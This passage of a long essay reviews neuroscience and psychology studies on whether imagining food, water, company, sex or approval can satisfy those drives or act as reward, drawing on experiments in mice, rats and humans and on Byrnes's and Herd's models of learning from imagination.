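The reply covers only false beliefs, but the thought "My friends would like this if they saw me" is often true, and people can think it whenever they want. For approval, Byrnes seems to accept that people do something close to reward-hacking all day. Something else must limit this, such as boredom, competition from other thoughts, or the need to actually be wearing the jeans.

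### Approval itself or its cues

How much reward imagined approval can bring also depends on what the approval drive responds to. If the drive responded only to cues such as a gaze or a warm voice, a letter would bring no approval reward. If it required someone's actual admiration, neither imagined admiration nor a mistaken belief that you had impressed someone would bring any.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that people want status itself, and gives as one reason that they plan careers over decades to get it. One commenter agreed that people use their understanding of the world to pursue status and make long plans for it, but doubted that they have a single, precise goal, suggesting that most have a loose collection of wishes related to status. Another shared Byrnes's doubt about what "status" refers to, and noted that grooming is a mark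 of status in some primates, but learning this doesn't make anyone want more grooming.

The critics' account fits Byrnes's circuit well. A drive that starts from faces and voices and spreads to whatever resembles them would produce loosely related wishes, including wishes for approval that nobody could give. Byrnes says people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. So an imagined admirer can matter even to someone who knows no real approval will follow.

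However, people also seem to want approval to be genuine. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) describes Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. If Alex cared only about cues, or about his future reputation, a trick that Hugh would never discover would do just as well. Byrnes explains that Alex imagines Hugh's reaction while planning the trick, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled, even though the real Hugh would be pleased later. This explanation doesn't require Alex's brain to have any special access to what Hugh really thinks. Byrnes adds that Alex might go ahead anyway if other motives were strong enough.

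A commenter worried that nothing would correct such imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that this kind of pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval, but he didn't say what would correct it afterwards.

The same mechanism might discourage long daydreams about praise. If Alex spent the afternoon in bed imagining Hugh's compliments, he might also imagine what Hugh would think of him for doing so. This would make the daydream less pleasant, even if each imagined compliment were rewarding. But it would work only if Alex thought about how Hugh would see him at that moment, and only if Hugh would mind.

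## Which drives have a check that imagination cannot pass

If signals from the body are what stop people from satisfying their drives with daydreams, imagination should fail most completely for drives that have such a signal and do better for drives that lack one. Researchers have studied what ends hunger, thirst, the need for company and sexual desire, the first three mostly in mice and rats. Experimenters can't instruct an animal to imagine food, but they can show it food without letting it eat, or let water pass through its mouth and then drain it away. These experiences provide more than a mental image does, so if they can't end a drive, imagining probably can't either.

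### Food in sight and food in the gut

AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, are neurons in the hypothalamus that are active when an animal is hungry. Well-fed mice eat voraciously when researchers switch these neurons on, and mice stop eating when researchers destroy them. Researchers generally used to think that the neurons' activity followed hormone and nutrient levels in the blood, and so changed slowly.

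Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, found a faster change in the neurons' activity. They made the neurons fluoresce when active and measured the light through an optical fibre in the brain. After a night without food, ten mice each got a pellet of chow. Five minutes later the signal had fallen by 37%, and about 96% of that fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter, which mice prefer to chow, lowered the signal by 54% in hungry mice, and by 24% even in mice that weren't hungry.

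The neurons that drive hunger seem to become less active when a mouse expects a meal, before any food reaches its mouth. This appears to count against the first view, but the drop reverses if the meal doesn't follow. When Chen and colleagues took the chow away after two minutes, activity rose again, although roughly ten times more slowly than it had fallen. In another test, they hid peanut butter under the cage, where the mice could smell it but not see or reach it. Activity fell by 12% in the first minute and returned to its starting level within eight minutes. An imagined meal is presumably weaker evidence of food than a real smell, so any effect it has on these neurons should be smaller or briefer.

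Nutrients make the drop in AgRP neuron activity last. *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity* (Su, Alhadeff and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a rapid, short-lived drop caused by the senses from a slower, lasting drop caused by calories. Nutrients were necessary and sufficient for the lasting drop, and its size was proportional to the calories the mice obtained. A mixture of hormones that the body normally releases during digestion also calmed the neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System*. After one experience of a food's nutritional value, sensing that food was enough to cause the rapid drop.

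These studies weren't designed to test Byrnes's model, but their results closely fit his overrule rule. Seeing food produces a guess that drives the neurons for a few minutes, until signals from the gut confirm or cancel it. Imagining food can produce at most the initial guess, without the confirmation from the gut.

Hunger can also persist while AgRP neurons are quiet, because mice start eating after these neurons have fallen silent. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* shows that the neurons' effect can outlast their activity. Stimulating them for as little as one minute made mice eat more afterwards. The effect built up over 30 to 60 minutes of stimulation, until the mice ate nearly as much as others that had fasted overnight. Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, attribute the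 lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger the neurons release. So even if picturing dinner silenced someone's hunger neurons for several minutes, the hunger that had built up during the afternoon should still make them want to eat.

Chen and colleagues think the neurons respond to the sight of food so that an animal stops searching once it has found something. They also suggest, more tentatively, that activity in these neurons is unpleasant. Finding food would then bring relief, and the animal would learn from experience that the unpleasantness returns unless it eats. This is close to Herd's proposal that the brain learns which pleasant thoughts lead to no actual reward, except that here the animal learns from a specific bodily signal.

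### Water that never reaches the body

Thirst depends on forecasts even more than hunger does. Ryan (2018) points out in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* that drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water gets into the bloodstream. If animals kept drinking until their blood changed, they would drink far too much.

Zimmerman and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from thirst-promoting neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure deep in the brain, while mice ate and drank. The neurons responded to signals from the mouth, then combined these with information about the composition of the blood. Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, added an intermediate signal from the gut. Signals from the mouth and throat track how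 much an animal has drunk, and the gut signal tracks how concentrated the fluid is. An animal that relied on volume alone couldn't distinguish seawater from fresh water.

Zachary Knight, whose laboratory did much of the work on both drives, told Scientific American that "the logic is very similar in both systems". In each, a fast signal from the mouth or throat estimates what the animal has taken in, and a slower one from the gut confirms it after a couple of minutes.

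Knight's group used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but the water never rehydrates it, to test whether the fast signal was a hardwired response to water. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) reports that sham drinking still suppressed thirst and reduced the activity of the thirst neurons. The effect was proportional to the amount drunk and lasted for tens of minutes after the animal stopped. It required water to pass through the mouth, and licking or swallowing alone did not produce it.

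With repeated sham drinking, however, the effect faded. The animals' brains evidently learned that this water did not rehydrate them, so the fast signal is a prediction that gets corrected by the state of the body. This is some of the best evidence for the third view, that the brain learns when a misleading experience brings no benefit. It also supports the first view, because the correction came from the body. If picturing a glass of water affected the thirst neurons at all, a thirsty person who did it all morning would get the same correction.

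The relief from thirst faded, but an animal that no longer gets relief from sham drinking may well drink more, since it is still thirsty and still likes the water. So a bodily signal can prevent false satiation without making the false drink less attractive, and this limit matters for the toy agent.

The equivalent procedure for food is sham feeding, in which an animal tastes and swallows food that then drains away. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, San Francisco, used both procedures in rats. It reports the same fading for thirst. It also found that the early signal of fullness from food depends on the mouth detecting calories, and that sweetness alone isn't enough. There is evidence that a glucose sensor in the mouth is involved. If this is right, the tongue and the gut both check food chemically, and an imagined meal can't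 pass either check.

### Thirty imagined sweets

People can report what they imagine, so Morewedge and colleagues could test imagined eating directly. They found that it reduces real eating, which seems at first to contradict the account above. In one version of the experiment, described in *Mental Imagery and Food Consumption*, some participants imagined eating 3 M&M's, others imagined eating 30, and a control group imagined putting coins into a laundry machine. Everyone could then eat real M&M's, and those who had imagined eating 30 ate fewer than either of the other groups.

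Imagining M&M's had no effect on how much cheese the participants ate. If it had relieved hunger, they should have eaten less of any food, so the result looks like habituation to one food. The same thing happens in real meals, when someone who doesn't want another potato still wants pudding. Imagination seems able to cause this loss of interest in a single food, which is one of the things that ends a course, but it doesn't reduce the need for energy.

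The effect of imagining food seems to depend on repetition. *Effects of Imagined Consumption and Simulated Eating Movements on Food Intake* notes that thinking about a favourite food usually makes the mouth water and increases the desire to eat. The desire falls only after many repetitions. Someone who briefly pictures dinner is therefore likely to want it more, which would help explain why daydreaming about food leads people to eat.

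At least one other team has repeated the finding. *Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake* reports it with gummy bears and walnuts, and with different numbers of repetitions. In its second study, the effect was weaker when participants had first done a task that taxed their self-control. The paper suggests that habituation depends on memory and so needs mental effort, but it presents this only as initial evidence.

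Herd's account could also explain these experiments. If unrewarded daydreams also lower the value of real food, as in the two-cue example, imagining thirty sweets with nothing to eat should make real sweets less attractive for a while. A test could separate the two explanations. If people have habituated, their interest should return after a rest. If they have learned that no food follows the thought of M&M's, eating a few real ones should restore their interest more than a rest would. On either explanation, imagining food makes real food less appealing without providing what the body needs.

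### Company and touch

Unlike hunger and thirst, the need for company has no obvious chemical signal. Yet in mice, at least, believing that others are nearby does not always end that need.

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. They used females because isolated males tend to fight or try to mate when they meet. They then measured how much the mice interacted during a ten-minute reunion. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more it sought contact, up to a limit at about five days. After five days alone, an hour together was enough to satisfy the need for contact.

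Recordings showed two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One is active during isolation, and mice avoid places where researchers stimulate it, so its activity is probably unpleasant. The other becomes active during reunion and inhibits the first. As with hunger, the initial change is quick and reversible. The isolation neurons became less active soon after a companion arrived, but if the companion left after a short visit, the overall pattern of activity moved back towards its isolated state within minutes.

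To find out which sense the mice relied on, the researchers kept seven of them in their home cage for three days, behind a divider with holes that let them hear and smell their sisters on the other side. At reunion, these mice sought as much contact as mice that had lived completely alone. Sight made little difference, since blind and sighted mice of the same strain behaved alike. Mice that couldn't detect pheromones also behaved normally. But a drug that dulls touch, given just before reunion, made the need take longer to subside.

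The researchers then tested touch without company. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after running through the cloth tunnel 30 times, they sought less contact with other mice. Running through the bare tunnel 30 times had no such effect. In recordings, the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons but excited only about 35% of the reunion neurons.

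A mouse behind the divider has excellent evidence that its sisters are there. If it has anything like a belief that it has company, that belief doesn't satisfy its need for company, and imagining company presumably wouldn't either. Touch plays roughly the same role in this drive as nutrients do in hunger. But the cloth tunnel shows that a drive imagination can't satisfy may still be satisfied by a simple substitute that presses on the skin.

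The same study also separates reward from satiation. Dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when the mice met again. When the researchers boosted dopamine there just before a reunion, six mice sought more contact instead of less, so the extra dopamine did not end the need sooner. An imagined companion that produced some reward might likewise leave an animal wanting company at least as much as before.

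It is less clear how far this applies to people. Even among mice, isolated animals of a second strain showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Most people have felt less lonely after a phone call, so touch can't be the only thing that relieves loneliness in humans. Wanting company is also different from wanting to be admired, since an actor surrounded by affectionate relatives can still long for a good review.

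### Orgasm from imagery alone

Imagination alone can sometimes produce orgasm. Komisaruk and Whipple (2011), in *Non-genital orgasms*, describe an experiment they published with the sex therapist Gina Ogden in 1992. They studied women who said they could reach orgasm by imagery alone, and compared those orgasms with ones the same women reached by genital self-stimulation. Heart rate, blood pressure, pupil diameter and pain threshold all rose by similar amounts in both conditions. Whipple told Big Think that they varied the order so that one condition would not influence the other, and that they found no significant difference.

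The measurements are good evidence that the women weren't just imagining having an orgasm, because people can't easily widen their pupils at will. On these measures, imagining the event produced the bodily response that normally follows the real one, although finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two responses were identical. Hunger is different, because picturing a meal doesn't put nutrients in the gut.

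The ability to reach orgasm from fantasy alone seems to be unusual. Butler-Bowdon's *Sexual Behavior in the Human Female*, a summary of Alfred Kinsey's survey, gives a figure of 2% of women. According to Whipple, 64% of the women in Ogden's doctoral research said they could do this, but Ogden had chosen women who reached orgasm easily.

Orgasms during sleep are much more common, at least among men, and Komisaruk and Whipple argue that some of them also start in the brain. In one laboratory case, a sleeping woman's heart rate rose from 50 to 100 beats a minute and her breathing rate from 12 to 22 during an orgasm that she described on waking. Some men with spinal injuries and no genital sensation also reported vivid orgasms in dreams. Dreams are a weaker test, however, because dreamers usually believe that what they imagine is real. The women in the 1992 experiment were awake and knew they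 were imagining, which is evidence against any version of the second view in which that knowledge always blocks the response.

Whether an imagined orgasm also brings satiation is harder to say. Researchers often use prolactin, a hormone that rises after orgasm, as a sign of satiation. *Absence of orgasm-induced prolactin secretion in a healthy multi-orgasmic male subject* (2002) compared nine men with one who could have several orgasms without the usual pause. This man's prolactin did not rise after any of three orgasms, although it should have if prolactin had nothing to do with wanting to stop. The result is consistent with a link between prolactin and satiation, but one man can't establish it.

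In *Non-Genitally Stimulated Orgasms Increase Plasma Prolactin in a Menopausal Woman*, Pfaus, Erez and colleagues (2026) measured prolactin in a 55-year-old woman who could bring on orgasms while fully clothed. Her prolactin rose to about 110% of its starting level after two and a half minutes of orgasm and to about 140% after ten minutes. After a Pilates session of the same length, it fell to 88%. An earlier case, of a woman trained in tantra, gave similar figures.

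These cases probably don't show satiation by thought alone. The 55-year-old woman, who co-authored the paper, used trained movements of her pelvic muscles, and Pfaus and colleagues think such contractions stimulate the pelvic nerves directly. The muscles of the woman trained in tantra also visibly contracted. So the evidence on satiation comes from experiments in which the body took part, while the strongest evidence that imagery alone can lead to orgasm comes from other experiments. Satiation may also depend on the kind of sex. *Sexual function and depressive symptoms in young women with elevated macroprolactin content* cites a finding that intercourse raises prolactin substantially more than masturbation does. If prolactin does track satiation, having a partner adds to it even when both kinds of sex end in orgasm.

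Sex partly supports the first view. Hunger, thirst and a mouse's need for company end with a signal that starts outside the brain, which thoughts can't produce. Sexual arousal ends in orgasm, which the brain can apparently start by itself, and imagination alone is sometimes enough. But if the lack of an external check were all that mattered, most people should be able to do what these women did. Nearly everyone finds sexual fantasy exciting but also needs physical stimulation to reach orgasm. Something else must limit imagination even when no external signal is required, and the first view doesn't explain it.

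Selection for a strict check on sexual desire may also have been weaker. An animal that could satisfy its hunger by imagining food would starve within weeks, but one that occasionally satisfied its sexual desire through imagination could still mate the next day.

### Approval

Approval has the least direct evidence of these drives. Imagining an emotional scene does affect the body. *Emotional Mental Imagery as Simulation of Reality*, a review, reports that scripts describing exciting pleasant events raise skin conductance, a measure of sweating, more than neutral scripts do. Imagined applause very probably does the same. This fits the role of bodily arousal in Byrnes's circuit, but it does not show whether imagining praise leaves a person wanting less real praise.

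It is also unclear what would satisfy the drive for praise. Touch is a poor candidate, since most praise comes without it. It could be a face or voice, although a letter of praise has neither, or the belief that one is admired. The drive may also hardly satiate at all, in which case imagined praise would fail to satisfy it for the same reason that real praise does.

A similar experiment to the one with the divider could test this in people. Researchers could recruit people who had recently had little recognition for their work, and have some imagine praise from a colleague, some read a real letter of praise from that colleague and some hear the praise in person. Everyone could then seek more praise, for example by choosing to show their work to a new audience. If only the praise in person reduced the seeking, the drive would have a sensory check like the one in mice. If the letter worked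 equally well and imagining did nothing, the check would more likely be whether people believe they were praised. If imagining also reduced the seeking, the drive for approval would be more like the sex drive than hunger.

The table compares approval with the other drives. Its entries for company are based on data from female mice, and "thought" means imagining without using muscles or objects.

| Drive | What imagination triggers | What ends the drive | Can thought supply it? |
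|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Saliva and craving; after many repetitions, less desire for that one food | Nutrients in the gut | No |
| Thirst | Unclear; even licking and swallowing without water don't quieten the thirst neurons | Water in the mouth at first, then signals from the gut and blood | No |
| Company | Unknown in mice; hearing and smelling companions isn't enough | Touch | Probably not, though soft cloth can supply part of it |
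| Sex | Arousal and, in a small minority of women, orgasm | Orgasm, with prolactin as a possible sign of satiation | Orgasm, in some people; satiation is uncertain |
| Approval | Some pleasure, and probably bodily arousal | Unknown; perhaps a face or voice, perhaps belief, perhaps nothing for long | Unknown |

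## Whether imagining a reward produces a real reward signal

A thought may be briefly rewarding even if it can't satisfy a drive. Picturing dinner leaves a person hungry, but if it triggers a reward signal, the brain should learn to picture dinner more often. If it triggers only a prediction of reward and no dinner follows, the brain should learn to ignore the imagined dinner.

### Telling a reward from a forecast

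Researchers usually look for reward in the brain by looking for reward prediction errors, the gaps between how well things go and how well the brain expected them to go. The Rescorla–Wagner rule compares the forecast with the reward that follows. In models that track a situation from moment to moment, a change in the forecast also counts:

error = reward + new forecast − old forecast

Suppose someone at a desk forecasts a reward of 0.1. Picturing dinner raises the forecast to 0.6, which gives an error of +0.5 although they have eaten nothing. When a phone call interrupts them, the forecast drops back to 0.1, and an error of −0.5 cancels the first one. According to the third view, this is how experience corrects a daydream. If picturing dinner also releases 0.2 of actual reward, the errors add up to +0.2 the first time, and the daydream keeps some of its value however often the person has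 it.

A burst of activity in the reward system during a daydream doesn't settle whether imagining a reward produces a real reward signal, because predicting a reward could cause the same burst. A more informative test is whether people learn something from imagining that lasts after they stop.

### Imagined meetings with acquaintances

Roland Benoit's research group tested this in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025). The group analysed data from 49 people, after excluding one who fell asleep in the brain scanner. Each participant listed 90 people they knew and rated how much they liked the last 30, since people tend to name their favourites first. The researchers then picked six acquaintances the participant felt roughly neutral about.

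On each of 96 trials, the participant saw two of these names and chose the one they expected to lead to a more pleasant scene. A sentence then appeared for eight seconds, and the participant imagined the scene it described. The scene could be pleasant, such as Sally wishing them a happy birthday, or unpleasant, such as Sally returning their bike broken. Two of the acquaintances, the favoured ones, appeared in pleasant scenes 80% of the time, and two others 30% of the time. The last two never appeared. After each scene, participants rated how pleasant it had been to imagine.

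All 49 participants chose the favoured acquaintances more than half the time, a very large effect (*r* = 0.87). But choosing them was the aim of the task, and people could have succeeded just by noticing which names came with nicer sentences. The ratings they gave outside the scanner are better evidence. Their liking for the favoured acquaintances rose compared with the two who never appeared, a moderate effect (*r* = 0.49). Liking for the other two didn't change. Liking also tended to rise more in people who chose the favoured acquaintances more often (a correlation of 0.40).

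The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Herd's proposal also relies on, described the choices better than the alternatives. It gave the best fit for 32 of the 49 people, and a rule that repeats earlier choices fitted better for 11 others. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each acquaintance starts with a value of 0.5, and a scene counts as a reward of 1 if the participant found it pleasant and 0 if not. Over many trials, the values of the favoured acquaintances settle near 0.8 and those of the others near 0.3.

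In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum rose and fell with the prediction errors calculated from the rule (*d* = 0.81, a large effect). When the errors were larger, this activity was also more closely coupled with the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people. Activity patterns in that region differed from one imagined acquaintance to another, and its overall activity tracked the value each one had acquired.

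Reading the sentences might have produced these results without any imagining. Dabas and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this. A response lasting the whole eight seconds fitted activity in the striatum better than a brief reaction to the sentence did. They also estimated from the scans how vividly people were imagining, and for the favoured acquaintances, more vivid scenes got more extreme ratings. Both findings help, but the experiment lacked a cleaner check, a group that read the sentences without imagining the scenes.

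Still, the result is some of the best evidence for the fifth view, that imagined approval does reward people. Many of the pleasant scenes involved kindness from someone the participant knew, all the participants understood that the scenes weren't real, and the learning lasted at least until the ratings afterwards. Like the pleasure people took in imagined pictures, this is evidence against the strictest version of the second view.

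It is weaker evidence against the third view. Participants didn't meet the acquaintances between the imagining and the final ratings, so they had no chance to correct what they had learned. If they met the real Sally and found her as dull as before, the extra liking might disappear. Researchers could test this by asking participants to rate the same people again a month later and comparing participants who had since met them with those who hadn't.

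The computer also chose the scenes, which matters for the fourth view. Participants couldn't be sure what they would imagine next, so they could be pleasantly surprised. Someone who makes up their own compliment knows what is coming, and once they fully expect it, the prediction error is zero. The compliment may still be pleasant, as an expected cup of coffee is, but they learn nothing new from it. Ainslie makes a similar point about solitaire.

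Imagining unpleasant scenes didn't make people like anyone less. Dabas and colleagues suggest that these scenes were less vivid and often merely neutral. In earlier work they also found that repeatedly imagining someone makes that person seem a little nicer whatever happens in the scene, which could have cancelled out any dislike. This effect resembles the ordinary effect of familiarity, and it makes the case for learning from imagined reward a little weaker than the main result suggests.

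### Blood oxygen is not dopamine

CU Boulder's press release about the study, *Your brain on imagination*, explains prediction error as a puff of dopamine that signals an unexpected pleasure. That describes the theory, since the study didn't measure dopamine. It used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of many thousands of cells by several seconds.

More blood oxygen in the ventral striatum could reflect dopamine arriving from the midbrain. It could also reflect signals from the hippocampus, amygdala or frontal cortex, which also connect to it. The dopamine interpretation relies on recordings from animals' dopamine neurons and on many earlier scans in which the human striatum behaved similarly.

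Even measuring dopamine directly might not settle the question. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025), a review, discusses the role of dopamine signals in learning associations that go beyond how good something is. A burst of dopamine during a daydream could therefore mean that the brain was learning which things go together, without finding the daydream rewarding.

Brain activity during imagining also does not always come from the imagined event. *Reward and Novelty Enhance Imagination of Future Events in a Motivational-Episodic Network* reports that the hippocampus, the striatum and the dopamine-producing midbrain were active together when people imagined future events based on words that had earlier brought them rewards. The words alone may have caused some of that activity.

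### Rats that pause before choosing

Recordings from single neurons don't rely on blood oxygen, but they require animals, which can't report what they are thinking. In *A functional difference in information processing between orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum*, Stott and Redish (2014) gave rats a choice between rewards that differed in size and delay. Neurons in the ventral striatum signalled information about the reward before the rats decided.

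In 2009, van der Meer and Redish had reported something similar in more detail. Five rats ran laps of a maze with four turns. Only the last turn determined whether they got food, and the correct side could change from one session to the next. During the early laps, the rats often paused at that turn. In earlier work on the same maze, during such pauses, neurons in the hippocampus that normally signal a rat's location had briefly signalled places further ahead, as if the rat were trying out the route in its head.

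In the new recordings, neurons in the ventral striatum that responded to food also fired more at the same point, the last turn, during the first ten laps, although there was no food there. The overall pattern of firing became more like the pattern at the feeders when a rat paused for more than two and a half seconds, and just before a rat turned back after going the wrong way. By laps 61 to 70, the extra firing at the turn had disappeared, but the response to food was as strong as ever.

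The signal looks more like a forecast that helps the rat choose than a reward. It was much smaller than the response to food, though averaging brief events over many laps may explain some of the difference. It was also absent between the turn and the feeder, where food was closer but the rat had nothing left to decide. The experimenters doubted that it was a prediction error, because a prediction error should have shrunk at the feeder as the food became predictable.

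The fading doesn't support the third or fourth view. The rats kept finding food on the correct side, so they hadn't learned that the forecast was false, and they hadn't tired of the food, because their response to it was undiminished. They probably stopped deliberating because they had learned the way. Alternatively, pausing rats may pay more attention to cues in the maze that predict food, in which case they may not have been imagining anything.

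### Raising dopamine activity by thought

If imagining good things strongly activated the dopamine system, people should be able to activate it this way when asked. MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Neurostimulation* (2016), looking at the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small region deep in the brain that produces much of its dopamine. Participants spent 20 seconds at a time trying to feel as motivated as possible, using whatever thoughts worked for them. According to Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016), some imagined parents or coaches encouraging them, which is close to imagined approval. For comparison, participants also spent 20-second periods counting backwards from 300 in fours.

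Without training, participants couldn't reliably raise activity in the ventral tegmental area (VTA). They then practised while watching a picture of a thermometer that showed their own VTA activity. *Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area* (Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues, 2018) analyses 19 people given this training, which consisted of three practice runs of five attempts each. Afterwards, people could raise the activity without the thermometer. Three comparison groups received no feedback, false feedback or feedback from the nucleus accumbens, and none learned to sustain activity in its target region.

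The failure before training seems to be only weak evidence against Byrnes's claim that imagined approval gives people a faint echo of reward thousands of times a day. An echo lasting a fraction of a second would hardly show up in a 20-second average, especially in such a small region. Participants were also trying to feel motivated, which isn't quite the same as enjoying something. And the averages don't show differences between people. Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center* reports that different thoughts worked for different people, and that some in the comparison groups raised their VTA activity anyway.

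The need for a thermometer is more revealing. By adulthood, everyone has spent years imagining pleasant things. If some of those thoughts had produced a strong reward signal, ordinary reinforcement should have taught people to find and repeat them without a scanner. That apparently hadn't happened, which suggests that any reward from imagining is usually weak, as the fifth view holds.

People may not notice when they succeed in raising their VTA activity. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Let's Get Fired Up* (2014) reports that participants who watched a thermometer unrelated to their brain activity felt as motivated as the trained group, and believed they had done even better. So feeling motivated doesn't reliably indicate VTA activity, and a pleasant daydream doesn't guarantee a burst of dopamine. The researchers hadn't tested whether the training changed what people did afterwards,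 so it is unclear whether raising activity this way teaches the brain anything.

A larger trial makes it harder to say what the training achieves. *Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which recruited 85 people. *Nature Medicine* published the results in January 2026. In the trial, 34 people received feedback on the VTA and nucleus accumbens, 34 received feedback on brain networks unrelated to reward, and 17 had no training. Everyone then had a hepatitis B vaccine.

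VTA activity rose over the sessions in both feedback groups, and the group trained on reward regions didn't do significantly better than the other. Lubianiker and colleagues point out that feedback training is itself a form of reward learning. Participants got a score and a smiley face after each attempt, and looking forward to a good score may have been enough to activate the VTA, whatever else they were thinking about.

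The trial also recorded the kinds of thought people used, and in sessions with high VTA activity they more often used thoughts involving positive expectation or excitement about something to come. The association was small (φ = 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match), but no other emotional or reward-related feature of their thoughts was associated with VTA activity. This fits a forecast of reward better than a reward itself, since the activity accompanied looking forward to something rather than pleasant thoughts in general.

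The trial attracted attention because people whose VTA activity rose more across training produced more antibodies after vaccination (a correlation of 0.31 among 60 people). But antibody levels didn't differ significantly between the groups, according to Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026). The trial therefore doesn't show that training the reward system improved anyone's immune response.

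Other groups have asked people to imagine more ordinary rewards. In a Zurich study described in ZNZ News' *individual training of the reward system*, participants thought about things like a favourite meal or a relaxing place while Lydia Hellrung and Philippe Tobler measured activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain. *Real-time fMRI-informed self-regulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports that training people to imagine positive futures increased their motivation, in a trial that included a sham-feedback group. The training targeted a frontal region that helps to work out how valuable things are, so the trial provides little evidence about dopamine. But the increase in motivation is the opposite of what happens to the toy agent, which stops acting once it can daydream.

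### Jhana

Some meditators may be able to reward themselves without any feedback. Jhanas are states of deep concentration that practitioners describe as intensely joyful. Hagerty and colleagues (2013) scanned one highly experienced practitioner during jhana and found increased activity in the nucleus accumbens. They concluded that he was stimulating his own reward system with his mind alone.

Scans of one person can show at most that something is possible. They can't show how many meditators could do the same, or whether this man gained the ability through years of practice or took up meditation because he already had it. The scans also measured blood oxygen, so they leave the same uncertainty about dopamine as the other studies.

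Jhana is also a poor model of a daydream, because meditators typically reach it by keeping their attention on one thing, such as the breath, and not by picturing something they want. If the joy is a real reward, then the brain can produce reward without food or company, which counts against a strict version of the first view. That wouldn't show that picturing a meal or an admirer produces reward too. It would help to know whether the joy fades with repetition, as Ainslie's theory predicts for a reward that someone can have at any time.

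### Why the brain can't just stop learning from imagination

Learning only from real events would be the simplest protection against self-rewarding imagination, but people need to judge things they have only imagined, such as tea-flavoured jelly. Without learning from imagination, someone dreading a difficult conversation couldn't feel better about it by working out what to say. Dabas and colleagues point out that imagining how a future event would feel can lead people to make more farsighted decisions. Imagination can also harm people with anxiety or depression, who tend to imagine bad outcomes. Without real events to correct it, what they learn from those scenes may help keep them ill.

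One version of Herd's proposal suggests that the brain blocks learning whenever a person imagines something without intending to do it. This would also block useful learning. *Fictive Learning in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Generalized Reward Prediction Errors* proposes that animals also learn about options they didn't take, by using an internal model of what would have happened. For example, someone who turned down a job and now pictures having taken it may learn what to look for next time, even with no intention of acting on the thought. Designers of some AI systems use imagined experience for a similar purpose.

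A better arrangement would control what gets credit for an imagined reward. The toy agent starves because it credits the reward to the act of imagining. When participants imagined a kind gesture from Sally, the value went at least partly to Sally. Liking her more gives a person a reason to seek out the real Sally, who can then confirm or correct the impression. If the human brain mostly credits the thing imagined, people could learn a great deal from daydreams without becoming much keener on daydreaming. This remains a guess, because Dabas and colleagues didn't report whether their participants became more eager to imagine the favoured acquaintances when they had no task to do. A follow-up experiment could test it.

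## When fantasy or simulated company replaces the real thing

If people credited imagined rewards entirely to the things they imagined, daydreaming about something should make them keener to get it. On average, that seems to happen with small pleasures. *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) combined 237 results, from 40,705 people, on how imagining consuming something enjoyable affects behavior. Imagining it made people slightly more likely to consume it, but imagining it repeatedly in one sitting made them less likely to, as happened with the M&M's.

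Buying a biscuit takes little effort, though. Some goals take weeks of work, and there pleasant fantasies may do harm.

### Pleasant fantasies and lower energy

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, followed graduates looking for work, students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients having a hip replaced. People who expected to succeed tended to try harder and do better, while people whose fantasies about success were especially pleasant tended to do worse. A belief-based version of the second view would predict a similar difference between plans and fantasies, since expecting something means believing it will happen. But these are only correlations, and people may fantasise more when they already find a goal hard to work towards.

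In the first experiment of *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011), 164 female students were asked to imagine looking wonderful in high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined being admired in them, which is close to imagined approval, while the others questioned whether the shoes were so glamorous. Kappes and Oettingen measured energy by systolic blood pressure, which rises when people get ready for effort. Blood pressure fell by 1.73 mmHg in the first group and rose by 0.23 mmHg in the second. The difference is small, and the type of fantasy explained only about 2% of the variation between people.

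Fifty students in the second experiment believed they were about to compete for a $200 essay prize. Those who imagined winning rated their energy at 2.18 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for those who imagined things going badly. In the third experiment, students imagined either an ideal week or simply the week ahead. Those who imagined an ideal week felt less energetic (2.27 against 3.00), and a week later they reported having coped less well. However, only 40 of the 49 students came back, and the comparison group's reported average for coping, 6.57 on a scale that stops at 7, is hard to reconcile with the wide spread of scores in that group.

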